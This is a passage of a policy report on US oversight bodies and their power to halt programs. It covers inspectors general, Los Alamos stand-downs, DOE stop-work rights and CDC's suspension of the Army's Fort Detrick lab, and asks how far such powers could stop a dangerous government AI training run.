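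The Secretary could probably block an inquiry into the Maven targeting system, because Maven processes intelligence and supports military operations. If the Secretary did so, the inspector general would have 30 days to tell Congress, and the Secretary would have another 30 days to give reasons, so Congress could wait 60 days for them. The notice does not suspend the block, so Congress would have to respond with its own powers, such as hearings, funding or new legislation.

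The Energy Secretary's power is narrower. The U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy* section lets the Secretary withhold certain restricted nuclear information and intelligence, but not cancel an inquiry. The Secretary must tell the inspector general why within seven days, and the inspector general then has 30 days to inform Congress. The rule could apply to a Genesis Mission model trained on nuclear weapons designs, though it normally would not apply to one trained on published chemistry data. If investigators could not see a model's training data or test results, they might be unable to judge whether it was safe.

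The U.S. Code lets the Homeland Security Secretary block inquiries, much as the Defense Secretary can. The Attorney General and the Treasury Secretary have similar powers, and a separate law gives one to the CIA director.

The case for these powers is that an investigation can expose secrets or disrupt an operation, and the official responsible for the operation should be able to prevent that. But inspectors general have staff with security clearances and can write classified reports, so Congress could have dealt with most of the risk by restricting who reads the findings. Instead, the statute lets the head of the agency running the system stop the inquiry, and its only check on that power is that Congress is told.

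Even that check does not apply if the inspector general chooses not to investigate. In April 2026 the Pentagon's new inspector general declined to investigate Army helicopter flights near a "No Kings" protest and the home of the musician Kid Rock. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Watchdog Declines to Probe Kid Rock Flights* (2026) cited the inspector general's letter, according to which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had authority to end any administrative review and had decided not to pursue the matter. Hegseth apparently did not need to use his blocking power, so nothing required him to explain himself to Congress.

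### Two reviews of police algorithms

The best-known inspector general reviews of government algorithms come from two cities. Inspectors general there work under local rules rather than the 1978 Act, but they also lack the authority to halt a system.

In Los Angeles, the police inspector general reports to the civilian commission that oversees the department, not to the police chief. In March 2019 the inspector general, Mark Smith, published a review of the department's data-driven policing. One program, Operation LASER, gave people points for things like gang membership, past arrests for violent crime and recent contact with the police. Officers paid special attention to "chronic offenders" with high scores. Smith found that officers selected people inconsistently and kept poor records. Nearly half of those labeled chronic offenders had at most one arrest for a violent crime.

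The police had suspended the list of chronic offenders in August 2018, months before the review came out. The chief, Michel Moore, ended the rest of the program in April 2019. Smith also examined PredPol, commercial software that predicted where crimes would happen, and found it hard to tell from the department's data whether the software worked. The department kept using PredPol for another year and then dropped it, citing the cost.

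Chicago's inspector general, Joseph Ferguson, published an advisory in January 2020 on models that estimated a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. The police had given scores to almost 400,000 people. Ferguson's office found the scores unreliable and the officers who used them poorly trained. It also warned that the models could count arrests against people who had not been convicted. The police department had stopped using the models on November 1, 2019, almost three months before the advisory appeared.

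These cases are weak evidence that a published report can stop a system, since the police had shut down much of what was under review before the reports came out. Police chiefs may have acted because they knew a critical report was coming, but campaigners were also pressing them in Los Angeles, and federal grants had paid for much of the work in Chicago. The reviews established what had gone wrong, which would make it harder for either department to bring back the same system.

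### The Veterans Affairs warning on chat tools

A more recent federal review concerned large language models. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets its medical staff use two general-purpose chat tools, its own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. Staff can ask either tool to summarize a patient's records or draft a note, then copy the output into the patient's file.

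The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) began reviewing its health service's use of generative AI tools on October 14, 2025. On January 15, 2026, before finishing the review, the OIG published a warning. VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from these tools. The chief AI officer and the acting head of a three-person AI institute were leading the work through an informal partnership, and had introduced the tools without coordinating with the department's patient safety center.

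VA OIG's full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026), cites an outside study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of the sentences were invented, and 44% of those inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Together, these rates imply about one potentially harmful invention in every 150 sentences. The study did not test VA's tools, so their error rate could be higher or lower.

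The inspectors could not measure how much staff used the tools for clinical work, but they found 135 prompts that employees had shared with one another, 79 of them clinical. They also searched the department's system for reporting medical errors, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. That result is not very reassuring, because the system had no category for AI and nobody could tell afterward which records a chat tool had helped write.

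The department had not classified either chat tool as high-impact, so the minimum safeguards in M-25-21 did not apply. It had classified Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact, though many of the shared prompts for the chat tools were for much the same work. Department leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine, but the inspectors called the analogy flawed because a search engine finds existing pages while a chat tool writes new text. One leader said the guidance was to avoid unnecessary bureaucracy and push risk management down to "the lowest reasonable level". M-25-21 does tell agencies to remove needless barriers, so the policy's own aims were in conflict.

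The January warning had some effect. The department gave the patient safety center a seat on an AI committee and began arranging for staff to report AI-related errors. In May, the head of the health service agreed with two of the inspectors' three recommendations and agreed in principle with the third, which was to define the permitted clinical uses. The target date for all three is April 2027, 15 months after the warning.

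The inspectors did not recommend suspending the tools, and the department kept them in use. The department also reported that it had given Copilot Chat access to web search, which might make its answers more current but changes the tool the inspectors had reviewed. An overseer with the power to halt the tools might also have left them running, since a chat tool can save doctors time and the inspectors had not identified an injured patient. But it could have barred the riskiest uses until the department defined which uses were safe.

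### The dismissals of January 2025

An inspector general who criticizes an agency also risks dismissal. In 2020 President Trump dismissed two inspectors general, saying he had lost confidence in them, and rebuffed lawmakers who wanted a fuller explanation. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring the President to give it 30 days' notice of a removal, along with a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons".

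On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) puts the number at 17. Trump had not notified Congress in advance. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the agencies then cut off the inspectors general's access to devices, networks and buildings. The White House called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

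Eight of the fired inspectors general sued, including those for the Pentagon and Veterans Affairs. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*, government lawyers argued that the law allowed removal "at any time and with no preconditions" because the notice requirement was in a separate sentence. On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the eight. She reasoned that losing 30 days in the job was not irreparable harm and that Trump could lawfully remove them again after giving notice.

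The ruling shows that the 2022 law gives inspectors general little protection. A President can comply with the law and still remove an inspector general within about a month, and may face only a claim for back pay for ignoring it. Reyes put the remaining issues on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, its 2026 case on the President's removal power. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for motions that could decide the case without a trial.

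The removals continued in the meantime. Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* recounts that Trump fired the inspector general for the US Agency for International Development in February 2025, a day after the office published a critical notice. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025) adds that the administration reportedly removed the acting inspector general of the housing finance agency that November for trying to give information to Congress and prosecutors. By June 2026 Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Who watches the watchdogs?*

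Acting inspectors general are even easier to replace. The President can replace one with another employee from any inspector general's office. He did so at the Education Department after René Rocque, the acting inspector general, told Congress that officials were obstructing an investigation into staff cuts.

The administration has also put financial pressure on the offices. In October 2025 it stopped funding the council that supports more than 70 inspectors general. CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* notes that the council hosted dozens of the offices' websites and hotlines. The cut therefore threatened the channels employees use to report problems. A spokesman for the White House budget office told CBS News that inspectors general had become corrupt and partisan. The administration later resumed funding the council but required it to seek approval every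 quarter.

The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department lost 19% of its staff between the end of 2024 and July 2026, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal government (Newhouse, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*, 2026). The Partnership's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that these offices were also completing fewer audits and investigations. Trump proposed cutting their funding by a further 12% on average for 2027, according to Piper's *Weakening the watchdogs*. Offices with fewer staff will probably struggle to hire people who can test an AI model.

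Some of the replacements have close political ties to the President. *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* (2026), a news article republished by Rep. Huffman's office, describes one of them, a former Republican congressman, praising Trump while attacking the Democratic governor of California. But such ties do not always prevent criticism. Cheryl Mason, the new inspector general at Veterans Affairs, had been a senior adviser to the department's Secretary. Her office began its review of the chat tools after the Senate confirmed her, and it published findings that embarrassed the department. It is less certain that she would publish such findings about a program the President personally championed.

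### A special inspector general for one AI program

Congress could create a special inspector general for a single large AI program, such as the Genesis Mission or a future state project to build artificial general intelligence. It did this for the 2008 bank bailout and the reconstruction of Afghanistan. The internal audit team that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would do some of the same work alongside the government's usual oversight.

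The main advantage of a special inspector general would be the ability to investigate across agencies. An ordinary inspector general covers one department, while a large AI project could involve the Energy Department, the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and several companies. The special inspector general for Afghanistan could follow reconstruction money through the Pentagon, the State Department and the US aid agency. In its final report, in December 2025, the office estimated that waste, fraud and abuse had cost at least $26 billion. A special office could also hire for one subject, and an AI office would need people who can design tests and interpret a training run, as well as accountants.

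Timing mattered in the two earlier cases. Congress created the bailout's inspector general in the same October 2008 law as the bailout itself, and the Senate confirmed Neil Barofsky as the first that December. He recommended that the Treasury make banks report how they were using the money. When the Treasury declined, he surveyed 364 recipients himself and showed that they could provide useful answers. The Afghanistan office dates from 2008, about six years after reconstruction began, so it spent much of its life documenting money the government had already wasted. An AI office created after a model was finished would have the same problem.

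A special inspector general would also have most of the weaknesses of an ordinary one. After the Afghan government fell in 2021, the State Department and the aid agency stopped cooperating with the Afghanistan office on some inquiries, partly on the grounds that their remaining aid was humanitarian and no longer counted as reconstruction. An AI operator could similarly argue that some of its models fell outside the program, so Congress would need to define the program broadly. Congress would also need to say whether the Defense Secretary's power to block inquiries applied. The President could still dismiss the special inspector general, who could warn Congress about a dangerous training run but would have no authority to stop it.

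## Safety offices and stop-work rights in the national laboratories

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the inspectors general can find a danger but cannot order anyone to stop work. Inside the Energy Department's laboratories, a technician can stop a task and a laboratory director can stop the whole site. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) describes five halts by managers at three laboratories in about 18 months. But nearly everyone who can stop work is employed by the operator, and the headquarters office that inspects the laboratories without being responsible for their output cannot stop work.

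### Four layers of control

Contractors run nearly all of the national laboratories, so some safety staff work for the contractor and others for the government.

| Layer | Reports to | What it can stop | Who clears the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | A supervisor employed by the contractor | A task that endangers workers | The contractor, under its own procedures |
| Contractor's safety office | Laboratory management | Whatever management allows; the director can stop the whole laboratory | Laboratory managers, often with federal approval for hazardous work |
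| Federal field office | The headquarters office that funds the site's work | Any work under the contract, if it causes serious harm or imminent danger | The federal contracting officer |
| Office of Enterprise Assessments | The department's leadership | Nothing | No role in approving restarts |

The field office has the strongest stop authority outside the laboratory. Under the standard safety clause in laboratory contracts, the federal contracting officer can halt some or all of the work if the contractor causes substantial harm or an imminent danger to the environment, employees or the public. At Los Alamos, that officer is the field office manager. But the manager's superiors also want the laboratory to get its work done.

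The Office of Enterprise Assessments, based at headquarters, inspects contractors and field offices. DOE's *Independent Oversight Program* (2026), an order approved on August 5, calls the office independent because it has no responsibility for managing the work or making policy. If its inspectors find an imminent danger, they must tell the responsible manager as soon as possible and follow up in writing within 24 hours. The manager must then reduce the risk. A manager who thinks the inspectors are exaggerating the danger can take the dispute to more senior officials, and the order does not require work to stop while they decide.

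The office's place in the department has also changed. An earlier version of the order, DOE's *Independent Oversight Program* (2015), as amended in January 2026, put the office under the department's Office of Management. The August order removed that provision. Under both versions, disputes over the office's findings can go as high as the Deputy Secretary, who helps run the department the office inspects.

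### A worker's right to stop work

Stop-work authority is a worker's right to stop a task that looks dangerous without being punished for it. At the laboratories, it rests mainly on a federal regulation, 10 CFR 851, which the Department of Energy (DOE) issued on Congress's instructions. According to DOE's *Chronic Beryllium Disease Prevention Program; Worker Safety and Health Program* (2006), the regulation took effect in February 2007 and built on protections the department already had.

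The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, gives workers two rights. A worker who reasonably believes that a task poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm to them may refuse it if there is too little time to use the normal channels. A worker who discovers that employees are exposed to imminently dangerous conditions "or other serious hazards" may also stop work. An electrician who found a live cable behind a wall that colleagues were drilling could therefore stop the drilling, even if only the colleagues were in danger.

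Workers must use their stop-work right responsibly and follow the procedures in their employer's approved safety program. After a stoppage, a supervisor and safety staff usually examine the hazard and decide what has to change. The regulation does not specify who can authorize a restart, so the contractor decides for ordinary tasks. Nuclear facilities have had stricter rules. GAO notes that at the time of the 2004 halt at Los Alamos, the department required a readiness review showing that a facility was safe to restart.

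Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the regulation does not apply to radiological hazards or work on nuclear explosives to the extent that separate nuclear rules cover them. A worker handling plutonium may therefore have to rely partly on those rules or on the laboratory's own policy. The department's workplace poster, DOE's *Job safety and health* (2024), lists a right to stop work in imminently dangerous conditions without making this distinction.

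In January 2026 the department proposed changing the regulation for sites under its Office of Nuclear Energy, partly to speed up the approval of new reactors. Nuclear News' *DOE looks to streamline worker safety and health regs* (2026) reported that the changes would remove "overly prescriptive, individualized approval requirements" for contractors' safety programs. The main changes it listed did not alter the right to stop work. But workers have to exercise that right through their contractor's safety program, so less federal review of these programs could weaken it in practice.

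### Contractors that check themselves

The department relies heavily on contractor assurance, in which a contractor inspects its own work, tracks the problems it finds and reports on its performance. Federal staff are supposed to judge how well each contractor's system works and then decide how much inspecting to do themselves. DOE's *Policy for Federal Oversight and Contractor Assurance Systems* (2016) sets out this approach, which is attractive because contractors know their own operations best and far outnumber the federal staff who oversee them. If contractors catch routine problems, federal inspectors can concentrate on the most dangerous work.

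This works only if somebody checks the contractor's system. Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board found in their *Review of DOE Safety Oversight Effectiveness* (2022) that the department was relying on contractor assurance without enough documented evidence that it was reliable. Some field offices could not produce any assessments of their contractors' assurance systems for certain years. When federal offices reviewed their own oversight, they mostly checked whether it complied with specific requirements, not whether it caught problems.

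The office overseeing the Y-12 plant in Tennessee rated the contractor's assurance system 28 on a scale of 1 to 30, with 30 the worst. It used the score to decide how much extra federal inspection was needed. The board's staff considered this good practice but questioned whether the office had enough people to do it.

No office that the board's staff reviewed had filled all the oversight positions it said it needed. Facility representatives are the federal inspectors who watch daily operations. At the Los Alamos field office of NNSA, the department's nuclear weapons agency, 79% of these positions were filled, but only 21% were held by fully qualified people. The department's staffing plans listed relying more on contractor assurance as one way to cope with shortages. An office could therefore rely more on a contractor's checks because it had too few people to verify them.

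The Department of Energy replied that its oversight was adequate, but its working group had identified room for improvement. The department promised several changes, including criteria for judging whether contractor assurance was effective.

Four years later, the part of the department that cleans up old nuclear sites still had no such criteria. GAO found in August 2026 that field offices at Hanford in Washington State and at Idaho National Laboratory had rated their contractors' systems "effective" without defining the word. *GAO Urges DOE to Address Nuclear Cleanup Contractor Oversight Recommendations* (Camden, 2026) gives some of the evidence against those ratings. At Hanford, a review found that nearly 40% of a sample of high-priority problems were poorly documented or improperly closed. Idaho's contractor reported 15 radiological events in eight months. At Los Alamos, where the field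 office had not reached a conclusion about the cleanup contractor's system, a breakdown in training led to a 90-day stop-work order.

The department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations and set completion dates running through 2028.

### The 2004 stand-down at Los Alamos

On July 16, 2004, Los Alamos director Pete Nanos suspended almost all work at the laboratory. In the preceding weeks, a laser had partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection, and staff had reported two classified computer disks missing. According to laboratory officials cited by GAO, employees had ignored procedures in both cases and then tried to cover up what happened. The laboratory had also recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in a year, up from 81 in fiscal 2002. Nanos consulted NNSA and the University of California, which ran the laboratory, before he acted.

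Managers and federal staff sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and rated 18 as high risk, 25 as moderate and 341 as low, including administration and unclassified computer work. Work they considered critical to the laboratory's mission or safety could continue under special federal supervision. This exception covered some hazardous work, including explosive tests for the weapons program.

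Riskier work needed approval from more senior people before it could restart. One associate director could clear low-risk work after supervisors had met with each employee and staff had completed required training. Moderate- and high-risk work had to pass a review board of laboratory and federal managers, then be approved by both the director and the field office manager. Work with removable classified disks also needed the Deputy Secretary's approval.

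Most low-risk work resumed within a month, and most high-risk work between October and February. Some of the hazardous work that had continued under special supervision did not return to normal until May 2005.

The cost of the halt is uncertain because the laboratory did not record how much time its staff spent on it. The laboratory estimated $121 million and NNSA put the upper limit at $370 million, but GAO concluded that neither figure was accurate. GAO explained the gap with a hypothetical unit that had $10,000 in daily labor costs and spent 10% of its time on high-risk work. When only that work was still suspended, the laboratory counted $1,000 a day, while NNSA counted the full $10,000 until all work had resumed. The laboratory also left out most of the administrative costs of supporting suspended work. Including them would have raised its estimate to about $155 million.

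Investigators concluded that the missing disks, which were part of the reason for the halt, had never existed, SecurityInfoWatch reported. But the reviews found more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, and staff had to fix 430 of them before the affected work could resume. The halt delayed several weapons programs, though only one major delivery date changed and almost all the programs had recovered by late 2005. Nanos called his decision "absolutely the right thing to do", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*.

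Some members of Congress thought the University of California should pay for the stand-down, because its poor management had made it necessary. NNSA planned to refuse only $14.3 million of the costs. GAO thought reimbursing most of the costs was reasonable, because the contract allowed halts for serious safety and security problems. Charging the university for the whole stand-down would have given the next director a strong financial reason not to call one, but full reimbursement gives a contractor less reason to prevent the problems that lead to a halt.

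### The 2013 pause at the plutonium facility

The second halt was smaller but lasted much longer. On June 27, 2013, Los Alamos director Charles McMillan paused work in PF-4, the laboratory's plutonium facility. The main worry was criticality, an accidental nuclear chain reaction that can start when too much plutonium is in one place and can kill people nearby with a burst of radiation. Safety rules therefore limit how much material workers may keep together.

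Staff had been breaking those rules more often. The facility had 15 criticality safety infractions in the first half of 2013, about as many as in all of 2011 or all of 2012, according to a trade report republished by the Los Alamos Study Group as *A Year After Pausing Plutonium Operations, Two-Thirds of Los Alamos PF-4*. The pause began in one room, where the safety board's staff had found nuclear material stored in violation of the limits. McMillan then extended it to the whole facility.

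Accounts differ on how much of the decision was McMillan's. NNSA's *TA-55 Conduct of Operations and Criticality Safety Programmatic Pause* (2013) states that he based it on recent assessments and reviews with the facility's staff. The Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* reports that federal safety experts had warned Neile Miller, then acting head of NNSA, and that she phoned McMillan and recommended an immediate shutdown. Both accounts could be true, since a recommendation from the head of the agency that funds a laboratory is hard to refuse, but the order could still formally be the director's.

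The case shows how an overseer can help bring about a halt without the authority to order one. The board's staff reviewed criticality safety in May, and the facility stopped work in June. But in a July letter to the Energy Secretary, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2013) wrote that some of the deficiencies were long-standing and revealed flaws in both federal oversight and contractor assurance, the systems meant to catch them.

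Restarting took about three years. The laboratory resumed operations in stages, and NNSA had to approve the plan for at least one of the final readiness checks before that check could begin. In January 2016 DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments published its *Review of the Plutonium Facility Restart of Fissile Material Operations*. The office found significant improvements in how staff wrote and followed procedures and labeled nuclear material (Tabirian, 2016, *DOE Review Identifies Improvements in LANL PF-4 Restart Process*). About 90% of operations had resumed by June, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's copy of another trade report. The facility returned to full operation later that year. Exchange Monitor's *PF-4 in Full Operation at LANL* attributes the original failings partly to weak commitment from management and the loss of key safety staff.

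### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright began loosening the rules for laboratories. DOE's *Secretary Wright Acts to Remove Red Tape, Accelerate Mission Execution* announced that laboratories could approve projects of up to $300 million under delegated authority; the limit was previously $50 million. It also extended a more flexible approach to worker safety on construction sites. *DOE eases regulation of national laboratories* (Zhang, 2025) reports that all 17 laboratory directors had proposed ways to improve efficiency. The senior Democrats on the committees that fund the department feared weaker oversight and asked GAO to investigate.

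A broader review, Project Velocity, covered roughly 80 department orders, including safety orders. The department later renamed it the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reports that the first phase revised or canceled about 58 directives, which the department had released by August 13. Berkeley Lab's contract included 34 of them.

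The department argues that the old rules took time away from research and production without making anyone safer. DOE's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) cites more than three decades of recommendations from Congress, GAO and the National Academies to simplify the department's directives, and says strong protections for workers and the public remain. The directors of Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore said that rules tend to follow particular accidents and are then hard to remove, according to *DOE Moving Forward with Project Velocity*, a post by Tri-Valley CAREs, a group critical of the program. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said laboratory leaders had told him that a building could cost them 60% more than it would cost a business across the street, Fox News reported. He accepted that sites handling plutonium need additional rules.

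The argument has some force, because a shorter list of rules could be safer. People who think most rules are pointless may ignore the important ones too, and after the 2004 stand-down, GAO described a long-standing attitude at Los Alamos that safety precautions were too cumbersome and not really necessary. But neither the 60% figure, which concerns construction costs, nor past reviewers' complaints about complexity shows which safety rules were useless. The directors also have an interest in the outcome, because they must meet production and research targets under these rules.

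Some of the changes directly weakened the Office of Enterprise Assessments. Under the August order, it may not repeat an assessment that a site has carried out in the previous 12 months or plans to carry out in the next 12. It also may not duplicate anything subject to contractor assurance. A laboratory could therefore put off an unwelcome inspection by scheduling its own on the same topic. The office must still evaluate the assurance systems themselves, and it can investigate serious concerns about an earlier assessment, so a determined director could probably get around some of these limits.

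The office also lost much of its role in checking repairs. Until August, it had to follow up on selected findings and confirm that managers had fixed the problems, and its director could choose to review any repair plan. The new order omits the follow-up duty and provides for a review of a repair plan only when the responsible manager requests one. It shortens one deadline, giving managers five working days instead of ten to report what they have done after a warning of imminent danger. But that report no longer goes automatically to the office that gave the warning.

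*FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* lists the Department of Energy orders that bind Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago. In August 2025 the department and the laboratory removed the order that set minimum requirements for contractor assurance. A year later they removed the orders on safety reporting, incident reporting and differing professional opinions, a formal channel for technical dissent. The order on integrated safety management remains, and other rules or contract clauses may require some of the same reports.

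Critics are more worried about weapons sites. The Los Alamos Study Group says in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Chronicles Concerns Regarding Lack of Access* (2026) that Los Alamos raised its annual radiation limit for workers from 1 rem to 5 rem, the legal maximum. The group also objected that the department was keeping the safety board out of the review of department orders as part of their dispute over the board's access.

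The number of federal staff has fallen at the same time. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026, found that NNSA had lost 11.9% of its federal workforce since early fiscal 2025, or 236 employees, including nuclear engineers. That left about 1,755 people to oversee some 70,000 contractor staff, or about one for every 40. Newhouse (2026), in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*, reported that GAO had also found reduced oversight of nuclear material security. Camden reported that the cleanup office lost 33% of its staff between fiscal 2023 and 2025.

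Together, these changes make the department rely more on contractor assurance before it has agreed on how to tell whether that assurance works, although any one of them might be defensible on its own.

### Whether these rights reach AI

A worker's right to stop work under 10 CFR 851 would cover some uses of AI at the laboratories. If a model in one of the Genesis Mission's robotic laboratories sent a robot instructions to mix chemicals that could give off a toxic gas in an occupied room, a technician could stop the experiment, because the regulation protects employees from serious hazards whatever their cause.

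The federal stop-work right probably would not cover the dangers people worry about most in advanced AI. Suppose an engineer at Oak Ridge notices that a model training on the Lux supercomputer can give workable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The model might endanger the public, but it exposes nobody in the building to a hazard, so the engineer would have no clear right under the regulation to stop the run. The engineer could report the problem to a supervisor, and the laboratory might have a broader stop-work policy of its own, but neither would give the engineer a federal right to halt the training.

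The laboratory director could stop the run, as Nanos and McMillan stopped other work. The federal contracting officer might also be able to stop it, since the standard safety clause covers imminent danger to the public as well as to employees. But a contractor could dispute whether an unreleased model posed an imminent danger. The officer would also need technical advice, which a field office set up to oversee buildings, chemicals and radiation may not be able to provide.

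The Office of Enterprise Assessments covers more than the worker safety regulation does. Its remit includes cybersecurity, gives priority to systems whose failure could have widespread effects, and extends to other critical functions if the Secretary asks. The office could probably review whether outsiders could steal a model's weights. Without the Secretary's request, it is less clear that it could test what the model itself might do. Even with a request, it could not stop the training.

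The risk ratings used in 2004 would not help much with AI either. They put unclassified computer work in the lowest category, along with administration, so it was among the first work to resume. This made sense when the main risks of office computing were to the user or to secrets on a disk. A laboratory that applied the same ratings to AI could let one associate director restart a dangerous training run.

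The department could extend stop-work authority to AI by adding a requirement to laboratory contracts that covers danger to the public from computing work. A false alarm would probably be less disruptive than one at a plutonium facility, because developers normally save copies of a model during training, so a pause of a few hours would waste computer time but little completed work. It would be harder to define what entitles an engineer to stop a run, because a worrying test result, unlike a live cable, may need days of expert analysis before anyone can say whether it is dangerous.

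## State regulators that can stop other state bodies

An engineer at a national laboratory who discovers that an AI model is dangerous has to convince somebody within the Energy Department to halt it. In other fields, Congress has sometimes given one part of the state binding authority over another. A civilian health agency can shut the Army's germ laboratory and decide when it reopens, and a civilian commission has similar power over the nuclear reactors of a federally owned power company. NASA and Britain's Ministry of Defence tried to create a comparable check inside their own organizations, with less clear results.

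### The pathogen program

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates American laboratories that handle certain dangerous germs and toxins, such as Ebola virus, anthrax and ricin. The health department's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service run the program. Congress greatly expanded it after the anthrax attacks of 2001, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017).

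The program's power comes from a permit requirement. The federal regulation, eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, bars anyone, expressly including federal agencies, from possessing a listed germ or toxin without a certificate of registration. Each certificate covers one location and only the agents and activities it names, and a laboratory needs approval before changing its activities. A certificate lasts at most three years, so it is an expiring approval, meaning permission that ends on a set date unless an overseer renews it.

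The regulator can suspend or revoke a certificate if the laboratory breaks the rules, or if doing so is "necessary to protect public health and safety". The laboratory must then immediately stop using the agents and secure them. It can appeal a revocation, but the revocation stays in force until the appeal is over. At the Energy Department's laboratories, by contrast, work can continue while officials argue about a warning from the department's own inspectors.

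### The halt at Fort Detrick

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, is the only Defense Department laboratory equipped to study the most dangerous viruses. In May 2018 the plant that steam-sterilized its wastewater failed. Inspection records released by CDC show that inspectors visited that month, the institute stopped some of its own work on May 30, and the Federal Select Agent Program suspended at least part of the institute's registration on June 28.

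The institute switched to treating its wastewater with chemicals, which complicated laboratory work. It reported two breaches of containment, on July 1 and July 11, 2019. On July 12 CDC ordered it to stop work in certain laboratory areas until it had investigated the causes. *Van Hollen, Cardin, Trone Press Army for Answers on Shutdown* (Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen, 2019) says a cease-and-desist order followed on July 15, while *The CDC shut down an Army lab* (Myers, 2019) dates the start of the suspension to July 18. A civilian agency had thus stopped the Army's work on these germs, including a test of an Ebola treatment on monkeys, within a week of the second breach.

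The inspectors' findings, which ABC7 later obtained, contradict an Army spokeswoman's statement that the lapses had posed no risk to employees. Inspectors found that a worker had repeatedly stepped partway into a room without respiratory protection while colleagues worked on a primate on a necropsy table. CDC concluded that the worker had been exposed to a dangerous agent in the air. Inspectors also used video to show that training had not worked. An overseer that had to rely on the Army's account might have missed both problems.

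Reopening took a little over eight months. The U.S. Army (2020) reported that CDC partly lifted the suspension in November 2019, but Army leaders and CDC had to approve each set of studies. After another site visit, CDC fully restored the registration on March 27, 2020. The Army could add its own conditions, but it could not restart the work without CDC.

Suspensions are rare. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2019 records 247 registered organizations, 189 inspections, and three organizations under suspension that year. One of the three is unnamed but is almost certainly the Army institute. The other two had been partly suspended since 2018 and received permission to resume work during 2019.

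### Standards that an inspector can check

The program's inspectors can arrive without notice. They work through checklists, and a visit can take one person a day or ten people a couple of weeks, depending on the laboratory. To judge how serious a problem is, they can use the Federal Select Agent Program's published *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, which grades violations as low, moderate or serious and gives examples of each. An inadequate warning sign on a door is low, failing to follow the procedure for putting on protective equipment is moderate, and letting an unapproved person reach the germs is serious.

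The document also links violations to remedies:

- A laboratory with repeated or serious problems may get the chance to follow a corrective plan with deadlines.
- An "immediate action" order stops one activity, one scientist's work or one area. Failed exhaust filters or a broken sterilizer can trigger it.
- A suspension stops all work with listed agents at the laboratory, because of an imminent danger.
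- A revocation removes the registration of a laboratory that is unwilling or unable to follow the rules.

This range of remedies makes it easier for a regulator to act. A regulator that could only close a whole laboratory might hesitate to do so over one faulty room. At Fort Detrick, the CDC began with an order covering particular areas and extended it within days.

### Where the pathogen program is weak

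Both agencies that run the program have their own high-containment laboratories. They agreed in 2015 that CDC would lead inspections of laboratories the Agriculture Department owned, but GAO found that the department's inspectors later led at least three inspections of laboratories it owned or operated. Officials said they had overlooked the agreement. GAO reports that under a December 2017 procedure, each agency now leads inspections of the other's laboratories. Britain avoids the problem by giving the job to a separate health and safety agency. American officials saw an advantage in their arrangement because inspectors can consult scientists in their own agencies.

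Inspections also miss problems. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had accidentally shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years.

The program covers only what is on its list. The coronavirus behind the 2020 pandemic was not listed, so the Fort Detrick institute could study it even while barred from unrestricted work with listed germs. This was useful in an emergency and gave the Army less reason to fight the suspension, but it also means a new danger can escape regulation until officials add it to the list.

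The health secretary and the Army secretary both work for the President. The Fort Detrick case shows that one department can stop another when the President does not intervene, but not what would happen if the President wanted the research to continue.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, needs licenses from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for its reactors because the Atomic Energy Act's licensing rules apply to government agencies as well as private companies. The commission can suspend or change a license by order. Nuclear weapons plants have no such regulator, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can only give advice about them.

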